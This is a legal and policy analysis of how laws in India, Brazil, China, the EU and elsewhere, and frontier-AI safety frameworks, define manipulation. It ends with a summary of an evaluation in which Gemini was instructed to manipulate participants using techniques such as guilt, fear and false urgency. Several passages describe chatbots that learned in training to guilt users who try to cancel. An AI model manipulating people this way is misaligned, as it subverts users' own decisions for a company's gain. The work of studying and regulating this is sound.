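India's Central Consumer Protection Authority wrote both a general ban on dark patterns and a list of specific ones. The government published a draft in September 2023 and the final guidelines on 30 November. The definition seems to have hardly changed between the draft, as quoted in Deceptive Patterns' *India released draft Guidelines on Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns* (2023), and the final text, as quoted in Vikaspedia's *The Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023*. Both define a dark pattern as a practice or deceptive design "designed to mislead or trick users" into doing something they did not originally intend, by "subverting or impairing the consumer autonomy, decision making or choice".

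The second half of that definition nearly matches the wording of the DETOUR Act, a dark-patterns bill that the US Congress never passed. The first half makes India's definition narrower than California's, which covers any interface that has the substantial effect of impairing choice. An Indian regulator apparently has to show that somebody designed the interface to mislead or trick people. That is hard to show if a chatbot learned during training to plead with users and no employee asked for it.

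The definition ends with the words "amounting to misleading advertisement or unfair trade practice or violation of consumer rights", which may add another limit. If they are a separate condition, the ban forbids only what Indian consumer law already forbade, which is roughly the reverse of the EU's exemption. They could also mean that every dark pattern counts as one of those offences. The first reading is more natural, and it would make sense for a regulator issuing guidelines, since a regulator has less freedom than a parliament to create new offences.

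The list grew from 10 types in the draft to 13 in the final version (Deloitte, 2023). It is unclear why the regulator added three, but the increase shows that consultation does not always shorten a list.

The list is more useful than the definition in the subscriber's case. She read and understood the plea, so it is hard to say that the chatbot tricked her. But the list includes "confirm shaming", which covers the use of guilt or shame to get a user to continue a subscription. This entry can apply to a chatbot's message as well as to a button because it describes the emotion and the result instead of the layout of a screen.

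### Brazil and China

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, borrowed the EU's most troublesome term, "subliminal techniques". A preliminary rewrite from 2024 would have banned AI systems that use "técnicas subliminares". The text is reproduced in comments by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights groups, and its allies. Their comments focused on police facial recognition, autonomous weapons and the list of high-risk systems. As in Texas, manipulation doesn't seem to have been the main subject of dispute.

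The Brazilian Senate approved a rewritten bill later that year and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, according to its official record of the bill's progress, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) was still proposing improvements. It described the bill's list of banned systems as open to additions but closed to removals. That restriction would give opponents a reason to contest each entry before the bill becomes law.

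China has issued final rules on software that imitates people. Its internet regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025 (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The draft dealt with addiction and other psychological harms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and applied to AI products that think and communicate like humans and "engage in emotional interaction". It was unclear whether that meant only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

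Like the companion chatbot bills in California and Washington State, China's rules cover a type of product, so their scope depends heavily on how they define it. They would almost certainly cover the subscriber's app, but it is less clear whether they would cover a general assistant that sometimes consoles people.

There is too little evidence from Brazil and China to tell whether drafters narrowed or widened the wording on manipulation, or why. Both countries do show that the concern has spread.

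### What the general clauses and the lists lost

Cuts to the text widened Australia's ban but narrowed South Korea's new law. Each word removed from the Australian clause was a condition that the regulator would have had to prove. The Korean law doesn't cover the seven categories of practice missing from its list, although consumers lost little if older laws do cover them. India's regulator barely changed its general definition and added to its list.

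Australian companies lost certainty. A designer who invents a new kind of farewell message can't look up whether it is legal, and must guess whether a court will call it wrongful interference or ordinary selling. Korean companies have that certainty, but Korean consumers are worse off whenever a seller finds a method that the drafters had not seen.

A legislature can reduce both losses by passing a general clause and specific rules together. In Australia's first consultation, this combination had more support than any other option, because the general ban could adapt to new practices while companies could learn from the specific rules what to do. The combination works well against the grey link, which the subscription rules cover. It is less effective against the plea, because the specific rules do not mention emotional pressure and the general clause depends on a word that parliament chose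 not to define.

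## How do the EU code and AI companies define manipulation as a model risk?

The laws described so far judge what a business does to its customers, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has to consider manipulation before there are any customers. Other companies may build the model into their own products, where it could write a companion chatbot's farewells, answer tax questions or draft election leaflets. The developer doesn't know who will read the output, what they will be deciding or what they could lose, so it can't judge whether the influence changed a decision or caused significant harm.

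A model can be assessed for its capabilities (what it is able to do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the products built on a model.

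The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. Independent experts wrote the Code. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

### Three wordings in eight months

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) called the risk "persuasion and manipulation". This category covered large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and misinformation that put democratic values and human rights at risk. Its examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The category was so broad that it might have included a chatbot that gave millions of people the same simplified history of a war without trying to influence anyone.

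The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, renamed the risk "large-scale, harmful manipulation". It no longer mentioned misinformation, the media or oversimplified knowledge, and it treated persuasion as a capability that could contribute to the risk. The drafters said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", which would explain the change to persuasion. They did not explain the cuts. One of their listed considerations for choosing risks was whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess them, and it is hard to see how a developer would measure one model's effect on trust in the media.

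The European Commission published a third draft on 11 March 2025 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The draft shortened the risk's name to "harmful manipulation" and kept it among the four risks that every signatory had to assess. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, objected in its comments (*EU AI Act*, 2025) that the draft let developers define both "harmful" and "manipulation", even though their commercial interests may conflict with public health. The company wanted the risk moved to an optional list. Hugging Face had an interest in lighter duties for small developers, but its complaint about the definition was fair.

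The final Code of July 2025 describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by "targeting large populations or ..." through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". This includes significantly improving a model's abilities in all three, particularly in long conversations and where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". The Code adds that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

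| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation, misinformation | Manipulation | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting |
| Awareness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Undetectable influence is a particular concern, but not a condition |
| Intent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Strategic" distortion |
| Who is influenced | People on a large scale | People on a large scale | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
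| What is at risk | Democratic values and human rights | Fundamental rights or democratic values | Democratic processes and fundamental rights |
| Election interference | Named | Named | Not named |

The final text again includes persuasion as a means of manipulation, so the word "distortion" has to distinguish harmful influence from good arguments, but the Code does not define that word. "Strategic" implies that someone has a plan, most naturally the model's user. But the Code also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk, so the plan might be the model's.

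The reference to decision-makers means that influencing a single person can be enough, as when a model talks a finance minister into a disastrous policy over several weeks.

The Code's treatment of manipulation barely covers the subscriber who tried to cancel her companion chatbot. Even if the app sends the same plea to a million people, the developer of the underlying model can argue that much weaker models could write it, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Her case is more likely to qualify under the Code's instruction to look for further systemic risks, which gives public mental health as an example. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, consider this example particularly relevant because some users' conversations with flattering models have led to delusions and self-harm.

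### What a signatory has to do

A developer that has signed the Code and is about to release a new model in the EU can't treat manipulation as irrelevant, because it is one of the four named risks the developer must always consider. The developer has to write scenarios of how the risk could materialise. In one, a political consultancy might use the model to hold a personal conversation with each of ten million voters.

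The developer then gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as research, past incidents, or interviews about the effects of AI on vulnerable people. It must also test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include experiments with human participants, simulations and adversarial testing. The testers should be able to get as much out of the model as the consultancy could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

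Finally, the developer estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports the results to the EU's AI Office and monitors the model after release. At a meeting in July 2026, signatories and the AI Office were still discussing how to do that monitoring, including how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

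The Code's weak point is that each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what a developer's framework might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code's third draft. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the threshold if its help makes attacks that kill more than 100 people significantly more likely to succeed. The summary describes harmful manipulation only as the capability to manipulate people at scale in ways that cause large-scale harm, which is circular. The Code does not prescribe this wording, so developers can change it, and two signatories could get identical test results but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

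Any definition based on harm is also hard to apply in testing before release, because no harm has happened yet. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes outcome harm, such as a bad decision, from process harm, the wrong done to a person when somebody tries to subvert her reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. It criticises both the AI Act and the Code for defining harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes, and argues that tests before release should cover process harm too. The criticism fits the Act better than the Code, which mentions deception and undetectable influence, though only as ways of producing a distortion and not as harmful in themselves.

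### Why manipulation stayed and discrimination moved

Large-scale illegal discrimination was also a named risk in the first two drafts. The second draft added an optional list of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material. It kept discrimination in the main list, although Torchio and Goodger write that it made discrimination optional. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. It also made risk tiers, the levels at which a developer must act, compulsory only for the four main risks, as the drafters explained in a note quoted by Tech Policy Press.

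The drafters' stated reason was that the optional risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", as quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) reports two further explanations: that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks many companies already used, and that risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models.

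CDT, a digital-rights group, answered the argument about overlap with other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside them. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a product on a biased model may also be unable to remove the bias. These objections are good because the laws the drafters named cover some of the same harms but mostly bind other companies.

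None of the three reasons explains why manipulation stayed. Other laws also cover manipulation, including a ban in the AI Act itself, and manipulation also happens mainly in finished products. The difficulty of defining a risk doesn't explain the choice either, because illegal discrimination has a far more settled legal meaning than manipulation.

A better explanation, noted by CDT, is that the drafters read the Act narrowly and kept only risks that arise directly from the most advanced capabilities. They probably assumed that more capable models are better at manipulation, whereas even a simple model can discriminate. Both assumptions are open to challenge. CDT cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better. Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance plays a major role in problems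 such as misinformation on platforms.

Industry pressure may have contributed to the downgrade. Torchio and Goodger cite a report that companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. But that evidence concerns the whole Code, and it can't explain why a duty to assess manipulation was kept.

The final Code only partly ended the distinction between tiers, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it for doing so. Non-discrimination and privacy are now examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other systemic risks, but only the four named risks are on every signatory's list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that fundamental rights hardly feature in these four, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

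### Is the wording on democracy too abstract?

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls the Code's reference to democratic processes an essential but abstract starting point. The organisation wants the Code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, invented news about candidates, and forged election records. It also proposes a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from the Digital Services Act, and wants the entry on manipulation to mention disinformation, targeted political adverts and deepfakes.

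Comparing the drafts strengthens the objection, because the first two named election interference and the final text does not. A developer can test whether a model will write a thousand personalised messages telling people the wrong polling day, but can't directly test whether the model undermines democratic processes.

But the proposed category would mix several problems. The organisation's list includes forged election records, which deceive officials and voters, and a government's undisclosed use of AI, which need not manipulate anyone. Adding examples to the existing definition would give developers most of the benefit without a new category.

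### OpenAI removes persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

AI companies also publish frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they track and the thresholds at which they will act. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, included persuasion and rated it on four levels. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The scale measured the strength of the influence regardless of the method, so sound arguments and lies counted equally.

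OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The new framework also set criteria for tracking a risk, including that the harm be measurable and severe. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual shift in public opinion would be unlikely to meet those criteria, even if it affected an election.

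A restriction on campaigning is easier to apply than a persuasion threshold because it depends on what the customer is doing, not on how the model influences people. But it also covers honest campaigns, and it doesn't apply to a companion app that uses emotional pleas to get users to stay.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonably expected result. Like the Code, the framework sets a high bar for scale, but it adds a requirement the Code lacks, a substantial change in what people believe and do, which testers can look for. Because the threshold covers misuse, it fits someone using a chatbot for propaganda better than a chatbot that learned to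 manipulate people in training.

Versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from October 2024 to May 2025 acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, on the grounds that the capability was not yet well enough understood. This is the plainest statement by any of these companies that the difficulty lay in the concept or its measurement. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

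OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU Code in 2025, so they have to assess models with systemic risk for harmful manipulation, even if their own frameworks leave it out. Meta refused to sign, so although it still has to assess systemic risks under the Act, it can argue for its own list of what those risks are.

### Did the model rules lose the same elements as the laws?

The Code omits several conditions that narrowed the legislation. A developer does not have to find that anyone was unaware of the influence, that a particular decision changed, or that an individual suffered significant harm. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights group, read the third draft as covering models not designed for manipulation if someone might reasonably be expected to use them for it.

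These conditions are probably missing because they make little sense before a model has users. The consequences are also milder, since a company that finds its model could manipulate people must reduce the risk to a level it considers acceptable, while a company that breaks the Act's ban on manipulation faces a large fine. American legislators similarly accepted a vague definition of dark patterns when its main effect was to invalidate consent.

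The harm threshold rose here, as it did in the AI Act. The Act's threshold depends on how badly individuals were hurt, while those of the Code and Google DeepMind depend on how large or important the effects could be. If a chatbot talks someone out of her life savings, she may have a case under the Act, but the model's developer has no duty under the Code to look for this kind of manipulation unless it could affect a great many people.

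## Which definitional problems recur, and how much do they explain?

Five difficulties recur in nearly every attempt to define manipulation in law. Drafters can fix each one, but the fixes conflict. If they drop the requirement of secrecy or intent, the ban covers more conduct, so they need another limit, usually a requirement of harm.

### Manipulation in plain sight

The best-known definition, from Susser and colleagues, makes secrecy essential, as they also argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). Secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reasons that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't, so manipulation must be hidden.

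Guilt trips don't fit this scheme. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A woman has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. The pressure is obvious, yet he has neither given her a good reason to cancel nor taken away her options. Klenk adds the example of a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She could explain how the targeting works, but she still starts to wonder whether she should have children.

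Klenk's other argument matters more to a regulator. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on customers' pride manipulates only those who fail to notice, so whether he broke the law would depend on how alert the buyer was. Klenk also expects this definition to lead to the wrong policies, because teaching the public to spot tricks is politically easier than stopping the people who use them.

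Klenk's own definition concerns the influencer instead. An influence is manipulative if the influencer wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method shows the target any reasons she has for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness" suggested laziness rather than scheming. A company that tests a hundred farewell messages and keeps whichever retains the most subscribers meets the definition almost automatically. Klenk admits that a great deal of ordinary selling does too. Klenk can accept this because manipulation isn't always wrong on this account, but a legislature that wants to fine people for manipulation can't accept a definition that includes so much ordinary selling.

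The more usable fix is to treat covertness as evidence of manipulation rather than a condition for it. Franklin and colleagues call covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails for guilt trips, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly. The final AI Act comes close to this approach because it requires that people be unaware of the technique only when the technique is subliminal.

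### Systems that nobody told to manipulate

Requiring intent distinguishes a system's habitual behavior from its accidents. Suppose a recommender system, while trying out options at random, once shows a grieving user a video that keeps her awake all night. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that a definition without intent would count an isolated event like this as manipulation.

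But if intent means a human purpose, the definition excludes the systems that worry researchers most. A recommender rewarded for watch time may learn to lead people into long series, because viewers who have spent hours on a series dislike stopping. A chatbot trained on human ratings may learn an authoritative tone because raters approve of confident answers, including wrong ones. Even a system trained only on short-term clicks could develop similar behavior, since its engineers repeatedly retrain it and keep the versions that make the most money.

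Courts are unlikely to find intent in the software. Krook (2025) points out in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that patent offices and courts in Europe, Britain and the United States have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor.

Researchers have therefore tried to define a machine's intent by its behaviour. In a definition by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. But foresight depends on what the system expects, which nobody can directly observe in a language model. Zhong and colleagues would avoid the question of intent by replacing "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban with "invokes", so that triggering a mental shortcut would be enough. The ban would then cover accidental influence again. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a middle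 category, influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it.

Foreseeability is probably the best substitute for intent in court. Krook uses Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit the king. The law can hold the hunter responsible for a result he expected, even though he didn't want it. A company is in much the same position if it rewards long conversations and sees its chatbot begin to plead with people who want to leave. An investigator can use test results and complaints in the company's files to prove what it knew.

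Commentators disagree about how far the AI Act allows this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that "purposefully" implies absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, a much stricter standard than the one in the Commission's guidelines. Krook thinks the test is what the company could reasonably foresee, but relies on the preamble to Parliament's 2023 draft.

### Influence compared with what?

Many bans depend on whether the person would have decided otherwise without the influence, which assumes that a choice can be made without influence. But a cancellation page has to put its buttons in some order. An organ donor form has to include people by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose, and changing only the default greatly affects how many people register.

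Suppose 30% of subscribers stay after seeing a plain cancellation page, 45% after a chatbot's plea, and 20% after a page that lists what they spent last year. The plea raises retention by either 15 or 25 percentage points, depending on which of the other two pages is the baseline.

Choosing a baseline is harder for recommender systems. If the baseline is the user's earlier views and preferences, every change counts as damage, including what she learned from the news. Some researchers instead estimate "natural shifts", the way people's preferences would have changed with no recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that "no recommender" is ambiguous, since it could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Under this baseline, a system that kept people moderate would also count as distorting their preferences if they would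 have become more extreme without it.

Franklin and colleagues ask about the quality of the decision instead. They define an informed decision by four conditions:

- The person fully understands the relevant information, the possible outcomes and the alternatives.
- The information is accurate and sufficient.
- Nobody is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques on her.
- She knows how far the AI system is influencing her choice.

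A regulator could work with the first two. Under the third, every manipulative technique would impair informed decisions by definition, so a ban on manipulative techniques that impair informed decisions would not need the impairment test. Hardly any chatbot user would meet the fourth, which resembles a requirement in the Commission's guidelines.

Another possible baseline is what the person said she wanted. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that a social network could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and consider their answers. The subscriber who typed that she wanted to cancel her companion chatbot supplied such a baseline without being asked. This baseline doesn't help with people who had no plan, or whose plans the platform has already shaped.

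For those people, the law can choose a baseline. California does this by requiring that refusing a data sale take no more steps than agreeing to one. An equal number of steps only has to be a fair baseline, whether or not it is neutral in some deeper sense.

### Harms too small to count

A harm threshold is applied to the worst that happened, but a chatbot may do its damage through conversations that each seem trivial. Krook discusses a Belgian man who, according to press reports in 2023, killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot that kept reinforcing his despair about the climate. Under the AI Act, harm can accumulate over time. But Krook expects such cases to fail on causation, since the man was already in psychological distress, and considers a lower standard that would require only that the chatbot contributed. Krook also gives the more ordinary example of a person who scrolls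 for longer than she meant to, which keeps her from doing the laundry on a given evening but may add up to years over her lifetime.

Some of the harm is also delayed. Franklin and colleagues point out that a system can change people's preferences long before it affects their behaviour. They wanted the AI Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour. That would cover the delayed harm but make the baseline problem worse, because preferences change all the time.

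Harm can also add up across people. The US Federal Trade Commission's approach of adding up small losses works well for money but badly for time. If a page loads one second slower for a billion users, the total delay is about 32 years, but no regulator should treat that as equivalent to one person losing 32 years.

Asking what the company took may be a better way to keep trivial cases out. Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that some manipulators are thieves, who use hidden terms or automatic enrolment to take people's money and time. Stealing $20 is still theft, though the amount affects the punishment. A manipulation law based on theft would cover the subscriber's $20 without a "significant harm" test. It would do little for the Belgian man's family, because whatever the chatbot did to him wasn't theft.

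### Bans that cover teachers and therapists

Most of these repairs make a ban wider. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a cautious approach that treats all intentional influence as manipulative. That approach would cover a program that arranges maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, because the program's purpose is to change what pupils believe.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish deception from manipulation more carefully. In their account, deception feeds false information into a person's judgment, while manipulation distorts the process of judging. Their examples of manipulative techniques include anchoring, in which the first price a buyer sees pulls her idea of a fair price towards it, and appeals to social conformity. A bookshop's bestseller table also appeals to social conformity. The AI Act's other conditions would protect an online version of that table,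 because selling someone a popular novel does no significant harm. But the Act would then be relying again on the harm threshold, with all its gaps, to separate prohibited practices from permitted ones.

Exempting the good cases by name is also difficult. Franklin and colleagues accept that psychiatric treatment may need manipulation or persuasion to work. But they feared that a company could use the exemption in Parliament's draft of the AI Act to escape the ban on subliminal techniques by putting "therapeutic purposes" in its terms of service. They wanted to limit the exemption to regulated digital treatments, but in 2023 only Belgium and Germany had national frameworks for assessing those.

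Political speech has no licensing body to defer to. An advert that uses accurate crime figures to frighten voters may well distort their judgment, but it would be dangerous to let the government of the day decide which adverts go too far.

Sunstein believes in a moral right not to be manipulated but is wary of making it a legal one, because the wording is likely to be vague or too broad. He advises starting with the most egregious practices. That approach seems right for penalties, at least where courts strike down vague laws. Lists of specific practices can also cover more than screen layouts, since Washington State's examples for companion chatbots include overt emotional manipulation.

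### Eighteen changes and the reasons for them

All five problems are real, but they may not be why legislators changed their texts. The table lists 18 changes to laws and bills since 2021, with any recorded reasons from the drafters or from others who followed or judged the text.

| Text | What changed | Direction | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Commission, 2021 | Technique, awareness and intent: only deliberate subliminal techniques | Narrowed | None found |
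| AI Act, Commission, 2021 | Harm: financial loss left out | Narrowed | Overlap with consumer law, as the Council later explained |
| AI Act, Council, 2021 | Intent no longer required | Widened | None found |
| AI Act, Parliament, 2023 | Technique: manipulative and deceptive ones added | Widened | Critics had called the ban unclear and too weak, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| AI Act, Parliament, 2023 | Harm: any kind, but only if "significant" | Both | None found |
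| AI Act, final text, 2024 | Scope: personality traits dropped from the companion ban | Narrowed | None found |
| Digital Services Act, 2022 | Scope: exemption for practices under two other laws | Narrowed | Overlap |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, 2026 | Remedy: an off switch for addictive features, not off by default | Narrowed | Disruption to business models and the consumer experience |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, 2026 | Scope: fewer limits on adverts that exploit vulnerability | Narrowed | None found |
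| Texas AI bill, March 2025 | Technique, effect and harm: mostly incitement to self-harm, harm or crime | Narrowed | Avoiding burdens and "listening to industry", said of the whole bill |
| Texas AI bill, April 2025 | Technique: deceptive trade practices removed | Narrowed | None found |
| California Senate Bill 243, 2025 | Technique: unpredictable rewards removed | Narrowed | Feasibility and paperwork, said of the whole bill |
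| California Assembly Bill 1064, 2025 | Whole bill vetoed | Narrowed | Breadth: it might keep minors off chatbots altogether |
| California Design Code, 2026 | Harm: "materially detrimental" removed | Narrowed | A court found the words too vague |
| US DETOUR Act, 2023 | Scope: consent needed only for experiments on emotions | Narrowed | None found |
| South Korea, 2023–24 | Technique: six designs instead of 13 | Narrowed | Overlap |
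| India, 2023 | Technique: 13 listed practices instead of 10 | Widened | None found |
| Australia, 2026 | Effect and harm: "unreasonably" dropped for manipulation, "material" dropped for harm | Widened | None found |

Thirteen of these changes narrowed a text. The recorded reason was overlap with existing law for three, the burden on business for two, and problems with the wording or its practicability for three. The other five have no recorded reason. If the recorded reasons are the real ones, wording problems explain between three and eight of the 13 changes, depending on how many of the unexplained five they caused.

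Eight definitional problems are very likely too many. Vagueness doesn't seem to be the main reason definitions were narrowed or dropped, because drafters often removed precise words and kept or added vague ones. For example, they removed the reference to user interfaces from the AI Act's ban and added the undefined word "manipulative".

The five problems better predict which limits drafters add when they widen another part of a provision. When Parliament extended the AI Act's ban to open manipulation and financial loss, it also required the harm to be significant. Australia is the exception, because it dropped both of its qualifiers and left the limits to an official commentary.

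### Rival explanations

Overlap with another law is the most clearly documented problem, and it probably also explains the Texas deletion of April 2025. But it is a convenient reason to give, since a drafter who wants both laws to apply can say so in one line.

The evidence for lobbying mostly concerns whole bills. A proper test would compare what companies asked for on one clause with what happened to that clause. The closest match is in Texas, where the consumers' right to sue was dropped after business groups objected, but that change did not affect the definition of manipulation. Australia is evidence against lobbying's influence, because business groups there wanted the law to cover a narrower kind of harm and did not get it. Lobbying seems to explain how much legislatures were willing to regulate better than it explains the wording they chose.

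Free speech is not the recorded reason for any change in the table. It could still matter before those changes, if American legislators never write the broad version because they expect a lawsuit. Australia's broad ban, which passed with little discussion of speech, is consistent with this, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

Competition between jurisdictions appears mainly in Texas, where opponents said the first AI bill would drive innovation out of the state. Copying between legislatures is at least as visible. Texas borrowed from the EU, and California and apparently India borrowed from the DETOUR Act.

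A shortage of recorded cases seems to make legislators leave a text unchanged more than it makes them narrow it. Parliament widened the AI Act's ban in 2023, when Zhong and colleagues could find no case of subliminal manipulation by AI. By 2026, however, governments were citing the lack of enforcement experience as a reason to leave the Act's list of bans as it was.

The 18 changes are not a random sample, because they come from texts that drew enough lawyers, journalists and campaigners to leave a record. A bill abandoned early because its drafters could not define manipulation would leave no record, so the table may understate that problem. Six of the 18 rows also come from the AI Act. Counting each law or bill once leaves 11, of which three have a recorded reason related to wording and three have one related to overlap with other laws. Some recorded reasons may have been given out of tact,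 since saying that another law covers the issue offends fewer people than saying that the industry objected.

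## What do current AI evaluations of manipulation measure?

Researchers test AI models for manipulation in two main ways. One is to count the manipulative techniques in a model's writing, which measures its propensity to manipulate. The other is to check whether people who talk to the model change their beliefs or behaviour more than a comparison group does, which measures the model's efficacy. Google DeepMind did both in March 2026 and found that using more manipulative techniques did not reliably change more minds.

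### Gemini against a set of cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a question of public policy, personal finance or health, rated an opinion or preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated it again. About a third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push them towards one side with specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked to the same model when it had only a hidden goal of arguing for one side and was told not to deceive people or make up facts. The control group read six cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

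Suppose a woman in Leeds rates her support for police using live facial recognition in public at 30 out of 100, and Gemini then argues in favour of it. If her rating ends above 50, she counts as having changed sides. If she had started at 60, she would have needed to reach 80, half the remaining distance to 100, to count as having strengthened her view. The researchers then ask her to sign a petition and to donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group they invented.

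In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask for a professional adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements. They could also ask for an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

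| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
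| Finance | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had the largest effect in finance. When it was told to manipulate people, the odds that someone would change sides were 3.4 times as high as with the cards, compared with 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 times in health. Its effect on behaviour was weaker, and the differences in donations, requests for advisers and supplement trials were too small to rule out chance. In health, the model with only a hidden goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

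Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who only read cards, so they can't show whether Gemini had more influence in India. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition regardless of who asked.

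### More manipulation without more influence

To measure propensity, an AI judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming outsiders, sowing doubt about other sources of information, and sowing doubt about the person's own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

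Despite this difference, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, they differed significantly on only three of 12 outcomes, all about belief. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, while blaming outsiders and sowing doubt about other sources were associated with more change. These correlations are hard to interpret because Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

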